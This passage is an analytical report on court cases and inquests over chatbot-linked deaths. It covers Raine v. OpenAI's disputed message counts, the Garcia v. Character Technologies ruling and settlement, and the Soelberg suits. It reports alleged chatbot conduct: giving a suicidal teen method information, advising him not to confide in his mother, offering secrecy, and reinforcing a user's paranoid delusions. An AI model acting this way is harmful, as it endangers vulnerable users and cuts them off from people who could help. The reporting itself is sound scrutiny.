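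Even a confirmed count of zero reports would be weak evidence that chatbots seldom come up at inquests. At the average rate of one report for every 60 conclusions, coroners could hear chatbot evidence at several dozen inquests without writing a report about it. The rate may be higher for these cases, since a coroner might well see a continuing risk in a child's death involving a new technology. Inquests are also slow. The average in 2025 was 31 weeks, and Leo's ended 94 weeks after he died, so many deaths from 2026 with chatbot evidence will not yet have reached a hearing.

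## Raine v. OpenAI: two readings of one conversation log

The coroners at the inquests into the deaths of Luca Cella Walker and Leo Barber had to rely on what police could recover from phones and accounts. In the Californian case of Adam Raine, the family and OpenAI both have the boy's conversations with ChatGPT but have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student from Orange County, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, searched his devices and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. In *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Raine and Raine, 2025), they argue that OpenAI's part in the death would have stayed hidden without that search. This is plausible, since American medical examiners rarely look into software.

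The parents want damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to protect minors and other vulnerable users. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They make the allegations about themselves from "personal knowledge" and all the others "upon information and belief", a standard legal phrase for things they believe but don't know first-hand. The second group includes all their allegations about how ChatGPT works and their counts of Adam's messages.

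### What the parents allege

According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024. He asked about geometry, Spanish verbs and the rules for young drivers. By late autumn he was writing about loneliness and anxiety, and in December he told the chatbot that he found the possibility of suicide calming. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods starting in January. They allege that he told it about several attempts in March and early April, and that it continued the conversation each time. They also allege that it drew him away from his family.

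The conversation log can support only part of this case. The parents also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week so that it could launch GPT-4o, the model Adam used, a day before a Google event. Their lawyers base this allegation on press reports and public remarks by OpenAI staff. A press release from one of the firms representing them, Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), adds that the family expects to submit evidence that OpenAI's own safety team objected to the launch. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, likewise reported what the lawyers intended to prove. They will probably need OpenAI's internal documents, which they would have to get through discovery.

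### The family's counts

In the August complaint, the lawyers counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, about six times as many. They also reported that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, with 181 scored above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

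The comparison between 213 and 1,275 is weaker than it looks because it counts mentions, not messages. One long reply could add several mentions, and ChatGPT's replies are often much longer than the questions that prompt them. A reply urging Adam to get help could also raise the total, because the name of the American crisis line, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, includes the word "suicide".

The flags are harder to interpret. The parents describe them as OpenAI's own real-time record of Adam's crisis, but their lawyers filed the complaint before discovery and do not explain how they obtained the scores. OpenAI offers a version of its moderation tool to outside developers, so the lawyers may have run Adam's messages through it after his death. The scores would then show what OpenAI's technology could have detected, which is a weaker claim than that OpenAI detected the crisis at the time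 and failed to act. OpenAI's server records should show whether its systems flagged the messages when Adam sent them.

Of the 377 flagged messages, 196 scored 50 per cent or less, and some of those may have been harmless. According to Adam's parents, the system also missed a photograph of his preparations that he sent in his last conversation, giving it a score of zero. The true number of messages about self-harm could therefore be higher or lower than 377.

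The 377 flags average about 20 a week over the roughly 19 weeks from the start of December to Adam's death. If the weekly count began at two or three, some later weeks must have been well above 20, unless many of the flags date from before December. The weekly figures don't show when the rise happened, but a week-by-week table would.

### The rise to 17 per cent

The parents used a different measure in their amended complaint of October 2025. They allege that self-harm content rose from 1.6 per cent of Adam's chats in January 2025 to 17 per cent of about 300 chats a day in April, which would be about 51 a day.

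A "chat" here probably means one message, or one message and its reply, rather than a whole conversation, since hardly anyone could hold 300 separate conversations in a day. According to the August complaint, Adam and ChatGPT exchanged more than 650 messages a day at the peak. If half of those were Adam's, he was sending about 325 a day, which is close to 300.

However a chat is defined, the 51 a day cannot be a count of moderation flags. At that rate, the first ten days of April alone would produce 510, more than the 377 flags in the original complaint for the whole period from September. The lawyers must have used a broader test for "self-harm content" in October than the moderation system used for its flags. The figures "more than 20 a week" and "51 a day" therefore measure different things, and the gap between them is not evidence of a contradiction or an enormous increase between the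 two court filings.

The percentages also don't reflect the change in Adam's total use. The share of chats with self-harm content rose about tenfold. If he had 40 chats a day in January, a figure chosen only for illustration, 1.6 per cent of them would be about two every three days, and the number of such chats would have risen about eightyfold by April. Neither increase shows whether ChatGPT made him worse, since someone whose distress was growing for other reasons might also write about it more.

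### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of the chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. A longer version of the story in Carrier Management (2025) gives the sources of help as "crisis resources and trusted individuals".

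OpenAI also argued that Adam had told ChatGPT about significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, going back several years before he first used it. The press quoted OpenAI's lawyers on this point, not Adam himself. But the parents' complaint quotes a similar statement from Adam, who told ChatGPT the day before he died that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The two sides therefore agree that the log contains such a statement but disagree about its importance. The parents need to prove that ChatGPT's design was a "substantial factor" in the death, which it could have been even if Adam was already at risk.

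The two sides also use Adam's messages about other people differently. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), which misdates the death to 2024, quotes OpenAI's statement that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, in his last days and weeks. The parents quote a similar message, in which Adam wrote that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury and she had said nothing. OpenAI can use such messages to argue that other people had a chance to help. ChatGPT replied that Adam was not invisible to it, which the parents cite as evidence that it was taking his mother's place. Both arguments rely on Adam's account of what happened at home, which the people he described had no chance to correct at the time.

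According to PolitiFact, J. Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers, responded that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability and that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to.

### Selective quotation

On the day it filed its answer, OpenAI objected in a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the complaint had used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". The complaint supports this to some extent. In the introduction, the lawyers quote one sentence from ChatGPT's reply to Adam's message about finding the possibility of suicide calming, and contrast it with the concern that a trusted person might have shown. Several pages later they quote more of the reply, which begins by acknowledging how hard such feelings are to share and telling Adam that he was not alone. The longer quotation makes the reply less cold, but still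 not adequate.

Elsewhere the lawyers quote a harmful answer from ChatGPT at length but replace the reply before it with a bracketed note that the chatbot at first resisted and gave crisis resources. They also write that ChatGPT "never refused a request", although that note describes a refusal and another passage quotes ChatGPT declining to make a picture of a public figure.

The lawyers do acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources, which they call "perfunctory", and that it answered Adam's most explicit messages by gently suggesting he reach out. They object that it then continued the conversation.

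OpenAI has been selective too. It said it had limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly, and it gave the transcripts to the court under seal. There are good reasons to keep a dead boy's private messages out of the public record, but the seal also meant that nobody outside the case could do the "full reading" of the log that OpenAI invoked. In an update on 17 December, OpenAI wrote that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision. It is unclear how much the court has released since then.

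Excerpts can mislead even a careful reporter. The German broadcaster DW, working from the published parts of the log, reported that ChatGPT had suggested professional help "a few times". That describes the excerpts fairly but, if OpenAI's figure is right, not the whole log.

### How both sets of counts can be true

The two sides' figures do not contradict each other, because each side counted something different. The table sets out the main ones.

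| Figure | Who gives it | What it counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 and 1,275 | The parents, August 2025 | Mentions of suicide by Adam and by ChatGPT | How many messages contained them, and how many were offers of help |
| 377 | The parents, August 2025 | Messages flagged for self-harm | Who ran the system, and when |
| More than 650 a day | The parents, August 2025 | Messages in both directions, at the peak | The total for each day |
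| 17% of about 300 a day | The parents, October 2025 | Chats with self-harm content | Definitions of "chat" and "self-harm content" |
| More than 100 | OpenAI, November 2025 | Directions to seek help | What counted as a direction, and when each one came |

Both sides can include the same reply in their totals. If ChatGPT gave Adam a helpline number and then discussed what he had asked about, OpenAI could count the reply as a direction to seek help, and the family could count it as another mention of suicide. The parents describe many replies roughly like this.

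Whether 100 directions is a large number depends on when ChatGPT gave them. According to the amended complaint, Adam had about 3,000 chats in the first ten days of April. Even if all the directions had come in those ten days, they would have appeared in only about 3 per cent of his chats, but most chats may not have called for one. ChatGPT could have given a direction in response to each of the 23 messages that scored above 90 per cent, or it could have given them only in response to milder messages.

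### What a neutral coder would need

A researcher could settle much of this by coding the log, which means sorting every message into categories under written rules. This would require four things the public does not have.

- **The full log.** It should include the times, the images and any conversations that Adam deleted, along with OpenAI's own safety flags. A copy taken from his account might lack some of these, so the coder would need OpenAI's records as well as the family's.
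- **A coding rule.** Someone has to decide in advance what counts as self-harm content and what counts as directing a user to help.
- **A total message count.** Without a total for each day, nobody can turn the counts into rates or say whether referrals kept pace with the danger.
- **Blind double coding.** Two people should code the same messages separately, without knowing which side had relied on them, and then compare their results. If they often disagree, the rule is too vague to support a precise figure.

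An exchange from 27 March shows why the rule would be the hardest part. Adam had described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, and ChatGPT replied that for now it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain. Soon afterwards it offered to help him "think through who might be safest" if he ever wanted to talk to someone in real life, and added that they could also keep it between themselves. OpenAI's lawyers could count the offer as a direction to a trusted person, while the parents read it as an attempt by the chatbot to control his access to other people. It is not clear from public accounts whether this answer is among the hundred that OpenAI counts.

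Clinicians have already done something similar for single questions. In a study described by Fortune (2025), Ryan McBain and his co-authors consulted psychiatrists and clinical psychologists, wrote 30 questions about suicide and graded them by risk. A request for general statistics, for instance, ranked as low risk. They tested three chatbots, which regularly refused to answer the six riskiest questions but were less consistent on slightly more indirect ones. A coder could use these grades but would have to adapt them to a seven-month conversation, because an otherwise harmless question may be alarming from someone who described an attempt the week before.

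The parents cite OpenAI test results that also suggest the surrounding conversation matters. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, and 73.5 per cent when they used conversations of several turns. The figures come from a document that OpenAI published with a later model, GPT-5. Because the figures are from test conversations, they cannot show how often ChatGPT failed Adam.

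If the case reaches trial, each side will probably hire its own expert to analyse the log. The judge could also appoint a neutral expert, giving the jury at least one analysis that neither side had paid for.

### Discovery against the family

OpenAI has also used discovery to seek material from the family. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for eulogies, any photographs or videos from Adam's memorial, and a list of everyone who attended. The family's lawyers called this harassment.

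OpenAI could give several reasons for such a request. People at the memorial may have noticed signs of distress before Adam began using ChatGPT, and OpenAI needs evidence of such signs if it wants to rely on earlier risk factors. A eulogy may describe how he was in his last months. The parents' claims also give OpenAI grounds to ask about family life. The parents allege that a proper warning would have let them prevent or monitor Adam's use of ChatGPT, so OpenAI can ask what they already knew about it and what they did. A claim for the loss of a son can lead to questions about how close the family was.

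OpenAI may not have needed the whole guest list. It could have asked the parents to name only Adam's close friends, teachers and doctors, leaving out neighbours who came to pay their respects. The family could object to the request, and a judge could narrow it or restrict who saw the material. It is unclear whether the Raines ever had to hand over the list. In its December update, OpenAI included "only seeking information that's relevant to the case" among the principles it would follow.

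Other bereaved families would still have reason to hesitate to sue, because the company may ask for medical records and private messages, and friends who came to the funeral may have to answer questions under oath. This is likely to deter families most when they have something painful to keep private, such as a history of mental illness or a quarrel shortly before the death. If those families don't sue, the cases that reach court will make users' home lives look less troubled than they typically were.

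Nobody has counted the families who decided not to sue. Many more suits have been filed against OpenAI since the newspaper's report, so the prospect of such requests has not deterred everyone. An inquest in England and Wales does not depend on a relative's willingness to go through this.

### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

Seven more lawsuits over ChatGPT followed in California in November 2025. The plaintiffs asked the courts to coordinate them with the Raine case so that one judge would handle the shared questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces the plaintiffs' summary of the eight cases and warns that it is partisan. Five of the eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, and living users brought the other three.

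OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another suit, opposed it. Their reasons do not appear in the judge's order, but the Raines had sued more than two months before the others and may have feared losing time. Tech Justice Law Project, which had helped file the Raines' complaint, was among the firms asking for coordination.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. His order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers 12 cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), published the day before, gives 13. The extra case may be a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which the plaintiffs had listed but the judge left out because he had no evidence that they had given proper notice of it.

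Murphy also paused all the cases until a judge was in place to run them. The parties still had to negotiate in good faith over any incomplete responses to discovery requests, but they could not ask the court to settle those disputes, and OpenAI could not pursue a challenge to the legal basis of the complaints. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* says the aim of coordinating the cases is to deal more efficiently with the issues they share, chiefly whether GPT-4o was a defective product. The plaintiffs can share OpenAI's internal documents about GPT-4o, but coordination helps less with the conversation logs, because someone still has to read each user's log separately.

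The number of cases has kept growing. There were about two dozen at the time of a July hearing, and Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years. By then, Microsoft was also a defendant. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a steering committee of six, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

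By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in Lebanon in April 2026, filed one of them. He too has counted words in his son's log, and told KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. As with the counts in the Raine case, it would help to know how long the sessions were and who used the words first.

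The known rulings in the coordinated cases are procedural and do not decide how Adam died. A central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service and therefore not subject to strict liability for defective products, while the families argue that some of its design choices were defects. If OpenAI wins on this question, the Raines would lose their product liability claims but could still try to prove negligence. It is unclear whether Schulman has set a date for the Raines' trial.

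## Garcia v. Character Technologies: what a settlement leaves unproved

Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, came closer to a jury trial than the Raine case has so far. She filed it in October 2024, most of it survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025, and the judge set a trial for November 2026. In January 2026 the two sides agreed to settle, so no jury will decide whether Character.AI's chatbots contributed to Sewell's death.

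Sewell died in Orlando, Florida, on 28 February 2024. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Both founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and they returned there in 2024. The suit was the first in a US federal court to accuse an AI company of causing a user's death, according to the New York Times Magazine article *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025).

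### The published conversations

Police unlocked Sewell's phone with a passcode from his mother and found Character.AI open. Over the next two months Garcia, who is a lawyer, reset his password and recovered some of his conversations. She also found a journal in which he wrote about one of the characters as if she were real. The family therefore had a partial copy of his chats before it sued.

The best-known excerpt is Sewell's last exchange with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He asked what she would say if he told her he could come home right now, and the chatbot answered, "... please do my sweet king". This wording comes from the May 2025 order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, which took it from Garcia's complaint.

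Other published versions differ slightly but have the same gist. In the order, the chatbot calls Sewell "Daenero", the name of one of his personas, a few lines before the end. Barron leaves the name out. In Garcia (2025), *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, her written statement to a US Senate subcommittee, Sewell asks about coming home "to you", words that are not in the order.

Less familiar excerpts show chatbots discouraging suicide. When Sewell told a therapist character that he might kill himself, it answered "Please don't" and suggested that he talk to family or friends or contact a suicide hotline. Barron reports that the Daenerys character also objected when he wrote openly about suicide, but encouraged him when he wrote about coming to her. The chatbot may not have treated "coming home" as a reference to death. One question for a trial was whether its makers should have foreseen and prevented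 that.

Garcia told the senators that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he needed to talk to a person who could help. That may be true of the Daenerys character, but the therapist character did suggest human help. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026) goes further and states that the AI character did not "de-escalate the situation" at any stage. This is hard to reconcile with Barron's excerpts, in which the Daenerys character told Sewell she could never forgive herself if he ended his life.

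### What the companies disputed

Character.AI lets users edit a chatbot's replies. When Garcia sued, the company's head of trust and safety, Jerry Ruoti, said an internal investigation had confirmed that Sewell rewrote some of the replies to make them explicit. He said the most sexually graphic ones "were instead written by the user". CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death* reported his statement, which was not sworn evidence. In it, he addressed the sexual messages and did not dispute the last exchange.

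A complete log could probably have settled whether any replies had been edited. Michigan Public (2024) reported, in a story about another suit against the company, that edited replies on Character.AI carry an "edited" label. The families' lawyers in that suit said none of the chats they cited had been edited. An expert in Garcia's case could have looked for the labels and checked them against the company's records, which might also have preserved the original replies.

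ClickOrlando (2025) reported that Character Technologies denied responsibility for the death. Google told CBS News that it had no part in developing Character.AI and had not yet used the technology it had licensed from the company.

The lawsuit produced some new evidence before it ended. Garcia told the Senate that her lawyers had reviewed other statements Sewell made in the minutes before his death, and had referred to them in a court filing of September 2025. She said she had not been allowed to read them herself because the company claimed they were confidential "trade secrets", a claim companies usually make about source code or business plans.

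### The ruling of May 2025

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit, arguing mainly that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of Garcia's claims and that Character.AI was a service, not a product. OpenAI now makes the second argument about ChatGPT.

Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but the company still had to persuade her that a chatbot's output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has ruled are protected speech. Conway answered that the Court had protected games because they communicate ideas, and that the company had not explained how words strung together by a language model did the same. She also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company hands a decision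 to an AI tool. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

Legal scholars disagree about whether chatbot output is speech. Barron interviewed Lawrence Solum, who doubted that chatbots have the consciousness and autonomy that expressive speech requires, and Eugene Volokh, who feared that leaving AI output unprotected would let the government control what people can read. The law professor Eric Goldman thought Conway plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech. But he too noticed the words "at this stage", and in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* he expected the defence to raise the argument again at summary judgment, once there was evidence.

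Conway let Garcia bring product liability claims over alleged defects in the app's design, such as the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to filter out indecent content, but not over the ideas or expressions in the chats. Goldman called this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss a defect in such an app without discussing what the app says to people. A trial would have tested his objection, since a jury would have had to decide whether the design or the words had done the harm.

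Conway dismissed Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She let the negligence claims proceed, along with claims against Google for supplying a component of the app and for aiding Character Technologies' alleged wrongdoing.

Some of the judge's legal conclusions read like findings, as the order's sentence about Sewell's addiction does. She wrote that the defendants "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing Character.AI to the public, but she was deciding only whether the alleged facts, if true, would give them a legal duty to take precautions.

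Conway's reasoning about Google shows how much can depend on assuming that the allegations are true. Garcia alleged that, before Character.AI's founders left Google, employees there had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Conway held that such allegations could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective. Goldman pointed out that she could not yet consider how Google or Character Technologies had responded to those warnings. If they had fixed the problem, or reasonably believed they had, the inference could fail.

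### How the ruling was misreported

Several news reports presented Conway's refusal to decide as a decision. The legal news service Mealey's, in *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds* (2025), reported her as saying that the chatbot's outputs "are not protected speech" and that Google's involvement "imputes liability to it". She had decided neither point, and in her headings on Google she wrote only that Garcia "sufficiently alleges" that the company is liable.

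Courthouse News reported that Conway had said the company's language models "are not speech", then quoted her sentence declining to decide whether their output was speech. TechSpot's *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected* said that free speech protections "cannot apply to a chatbot". An article on the website of the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University kept both of her qualifications, "not prepared" and "at this stage", without being longer or harder to read.

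These errors about the law also affect what readers believe about Sewell's death. A reader told that a judge had found Google liable would reasonably assume she had also found that the chatbot caused the death, because liability requires causation.

### Which terms are public

A court filing of 7 January 2026 announced the agreement, and Conway dismissed the case the same day. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the case. The agreement covered Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other families' cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

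The public knows who settled and when, but not the terms. No published document shows how much was paid, or whether any defendant admitted anything or promised to change its product. About a week after the settlement, Character.AI and the plaintiffs' law firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, issued a joint statement praising the company's recent safety measures. They said the families would continue their "education and advocacy efforts", so the settlement apparently lets them speak publicly, at least to some extent.

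The parties first described the settlement as "in principle", and *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) used the same phrase. By July, a company spokesperson was telling the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the company had "reached a comprehensive settlement of all claims" in the families' lawsuits. The omission of "in principle" suggests that the parties had finalised the settlement, though no public filing sets out the final agreement. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for under-18s in autumn 2025, before the settlement, so the ban should not be counted as one of the terms.

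### The evidence a trial would have produced

Discovery was under way when the case ended. Conway had given Garcia time to gather evidence on whether the Florida court had power over the founders, but later refused at that stage to make them hand over tax returns and bank statements, MLex reported. It is unclear how many depositions the lawyers had taken. Protective orders often require each side to return or destroy confidential documents when a case ends, so material Garcia's lawyers had read may never become public.

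Google's internal documents might have been the most revealing. Former employees told Barron, anonymously, that in about 2020 the head of safety for Meena, a Google chatbot, wrote a memo on how the chatbot should handle difficult subjects, including suicide. Shazeer and De Freitas were Meena's lead engineers, and the memo's author later joined them at Character.AI. The memo could show that they understood the danger, or that they had a sensible plan for dealing with it. At trial, a lawyer could have shown Shazeer the memo and questioned him about which was true.

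Expert witnesses would have had to address causation. Sewell's therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, had diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder and blamed social media. His parents had confiscated his phone five days before he died. The complaint describes an addiction, but Garcia told Barron that after reading more of the chats and the journal, she came to see her son as grieving for a companion he had lost. These are different accounts of how the app harmed him, and a psychologist testifying for Garcia would have had to defend one or a combination of them under cross-examination.

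Engineers could have testified about whether a safer design was feasible in 2023. More recent models vary widely in how well they notice indirect signs of distress. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested six models on ordinary conversations with scattered hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Four models met the standards of experienced support workers in 3 to 6 per cent of these conversations, while the other two, both Claude models from Anthropic, did so in 59 to 87 per cent. This suggests that design matters, but it is not evidence of what Character Technologies could have built in 2023.

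The settlement also meant that no higher court ruled on the speech question. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as the free-speech group FIRE notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. An appeal would normally have come after a verdict.

### Litigation that opened company files

A settlement can make documents public. In the 1990s, American states sued tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. Minnesota settled its case in May 1998, late in the trial, and the settlement required the companies to keep millions of pages of documents in a depository open to the public. That November, 46 states and the largest cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which required the companies to put their litigation documents online. The University of California, San Francisco now keeps them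 in a searchable archive, and researchers have used them to reconstruct what the companies knew about addiction and cancer.

UCSF and Johns Hopkins University opened a similar archive in 2021 for documents from lawsuits over opioid painkillers. Some came from settlements with states. In a settlement with state attorneys general that year, McKinsey, a consulting firm that had advised opioid makers on sales, agreed to make tens of thousands of its documents public.

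The states that sued the tobacco companies had bargaining power that a single family lacks. They were suing over harm to whole populations, and they could demand the publication of internal documents as well as money. Unlike a family, they had no child's private messages to protect. The companies also wanted to end dozens of cases at once, so they were willing to accept publication.

The 2026 trials over social media and young people made documents public in a different way, as exhibits. The Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial Over Youth Addiction* (2026) reports that TikTok settled with the plaintiff on undisclosed terms just before the first trial in Los Angeles, a week after Snap did. Meta and Google's YouTube went to trial. Lawyers questioned Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in front of the jury about internal company messages, and reporters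 could describe what they saw. A settlement by one defendant therefore need not stop documents from coming out if another defendant goes to trial, but in Garcia's case all the defendants settled together.

Trial exhibits are the most likely source of documents about chatbots. If one family in the coordinated San Francisco cases settled with OpenAI, many other plaintiffs would still be seeking the same files. OpenAI could settle with all of them, as Character.AI did with the families suing it, but each new suit makes that harder. State attorneys general are also suing OpenAI and could insist that it publish documents, as states did with the tobacco companies. A family could ask for publication too, but might have to accept less money or wait longer in return. Journalists can ask a judge to unseal papers already filed with the court.

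### Why a family might settle

A trial would have made Sewell's most intimate messages public. Many were sexual, and lawyers would have argued in open court over which he had written himself. His two younger brothers would have grown up with the coverage. Garcia had already chosen to make a good deal public, including by sharing chats with Barron, but at a trial the defence would also have chosen what to show.

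Garcia could also have lost. Barron notes that parents lost each time they sued over a song by Ozzy Osbourne, the game Dungeons & Dragons and the video game Mortal Kombat after a child's death. He expected an appeal whoever won, possibly as far as the Supreme Court. Even if a jury had awarded Garcia money in November 2026, the litigation might have continued for years, and she might have received nothing if the appeal judges decided that a chatbot's words were protected speech. She instead reached an agreement within 15 months of filing.

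The parties to a private settlement could keep a child's conversations confidential and still publish the company's safety tests, design decisions and internal warnings, with names removed where necessary. This would give researchers records that relatives cannot recover from a phone. But the company would have to agree, and it has little reason to do so unless the plaintiffs can credibly threaten a trial.

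## Obtaining conversation logs: the Soelberg deaths and the newspaper copyright case

The families of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer found conversations on the boys' own devices. Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, of Greenwich, Connecticut, and then himself on 5 August 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He had posted some of those conversations online. Adams's estate wanted the rest and alleges that OpenAI refused to hand them over.

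A copyright case produced far more conversations. The New York Times and other publishers obtained 20 million ChatGPT logs from OpenAI, but researchers who study harm cannot use them.

### The chats Soelberg posted

Soelberg, a former tech worker, had posted YouTube videos in which he scrolled through his exchanges with ChatGPT. Those videos are the main public source for what it told him. The lawsuits allege that the chatbot reinforced his belief that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). But The Blaze's *'Validated ... paranoid delusions about his own mother'* (2025) reported that the public chats contain no planning of either death.

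Soelberg chose what to film. If ChatGPT had urged him to see a doctor, he would have had little reason to show that to an audience, and even less reason to publish a conversation about killing someone. The videos could therefore leave out the strongest evidence both for and against OpenAI.

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 11 December 2025. The defendants include OpenAI, Sam Altman, Microsoft, and OpenAI employees and investors (Courthouse News, *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025). The bank alleges that OpenAI is withholding the complete chat history and has cited a separate confidentiality agreement (Particle.news, *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*). It is unclear who made that agreement or what it covers. OpenAI publicly called the situation heartbreaking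 and said it would review the filings, but did not address the merits of the allegations (Associated Press in Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI may have had a reason to hesitate, because the bank represents the victim, who had no right to her son's account while he was alive. The administrator of Soelberg's estate, Emily Lyons, has a more obvious claim to his chats.

### Two lawsuits over the same conversations

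Lyons sued OpenAI in the federal court in San Francisco on 29 December 2025. OpenAI asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause her case because it largely overlapped with the bank's suit in state court. The company relied on the Colorado River doctrine, which is named after a 1976 Supreme Court decision and lets a federal court defer to a similar state case in exceptional circumstances.

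Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. The state case asks whether ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg killing his mother, and the federal case asks whether it contributed to his suicide. A company's duty to warn depends on the risks it knew about, and OpenAI might have known of a danger to users but not to other people, or the reverse. Seeborg therefore had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything in the federal one, Daily Journal reported. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

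The ruling lets Lyons seek the chat history herself through discovery. This could matter because Judge Murphy coordinated and paused the bank's suit, along with others, in February 2026. Lyons's lawyers need signs that Soelberg was a danger to himself, while the bank's lawyers need signs that he was a danger to his mother, so the two estates may look for different things in the same log. It is unclear whether either estate has received the full history, and even if they have, a protective order could keep it from the public.

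### What the missing chats could change

The published chats do not show what Soelberg and ChatGPT discussed in the days before the deaths. He may have described a quarrel with his mother, and ChatGPT may have calmed him or made him more suspicious. Or he may hardly have used it that week. Each possibility would support a different account of the deaths.

A gap in the logs from the last few days before the deaths is worse than an equally long gap in the spring. Someone who held a delusion for months without acting on it may have acted because of something new, and the missing chats might show what it was. Their absence also makes the surviving chats harder to interpret. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's memory feature carried material from earlier conversations into later ones. If so, an odd reply in a published chat may refer to something Soelberg wrote in a missing one.

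If a party in a federal case loses electronic records that it should have kept, and the judge finds that it meant to deprive its opponent of them, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party. It is too early to presume this about Soelberg's chats, because the bank accuses OpenAI of withholding them, and withheld chats may still exist.

### The order to keep deleted chats

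For part of 2025, a court order in the copyright case affected what data OpenAI had to keep about all ordinary users, including Soelberg. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other publishers brought similar cases. The plaintiffs also alleged that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its answers, so they wanted to see what it had written to users.

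On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, and store separately, any logs of its models' output that it would normally have deleted. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

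The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI still stores a limited set of user data from April to September of that year, which only a small legal and security team can open. It no longer has to keep conversations from the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

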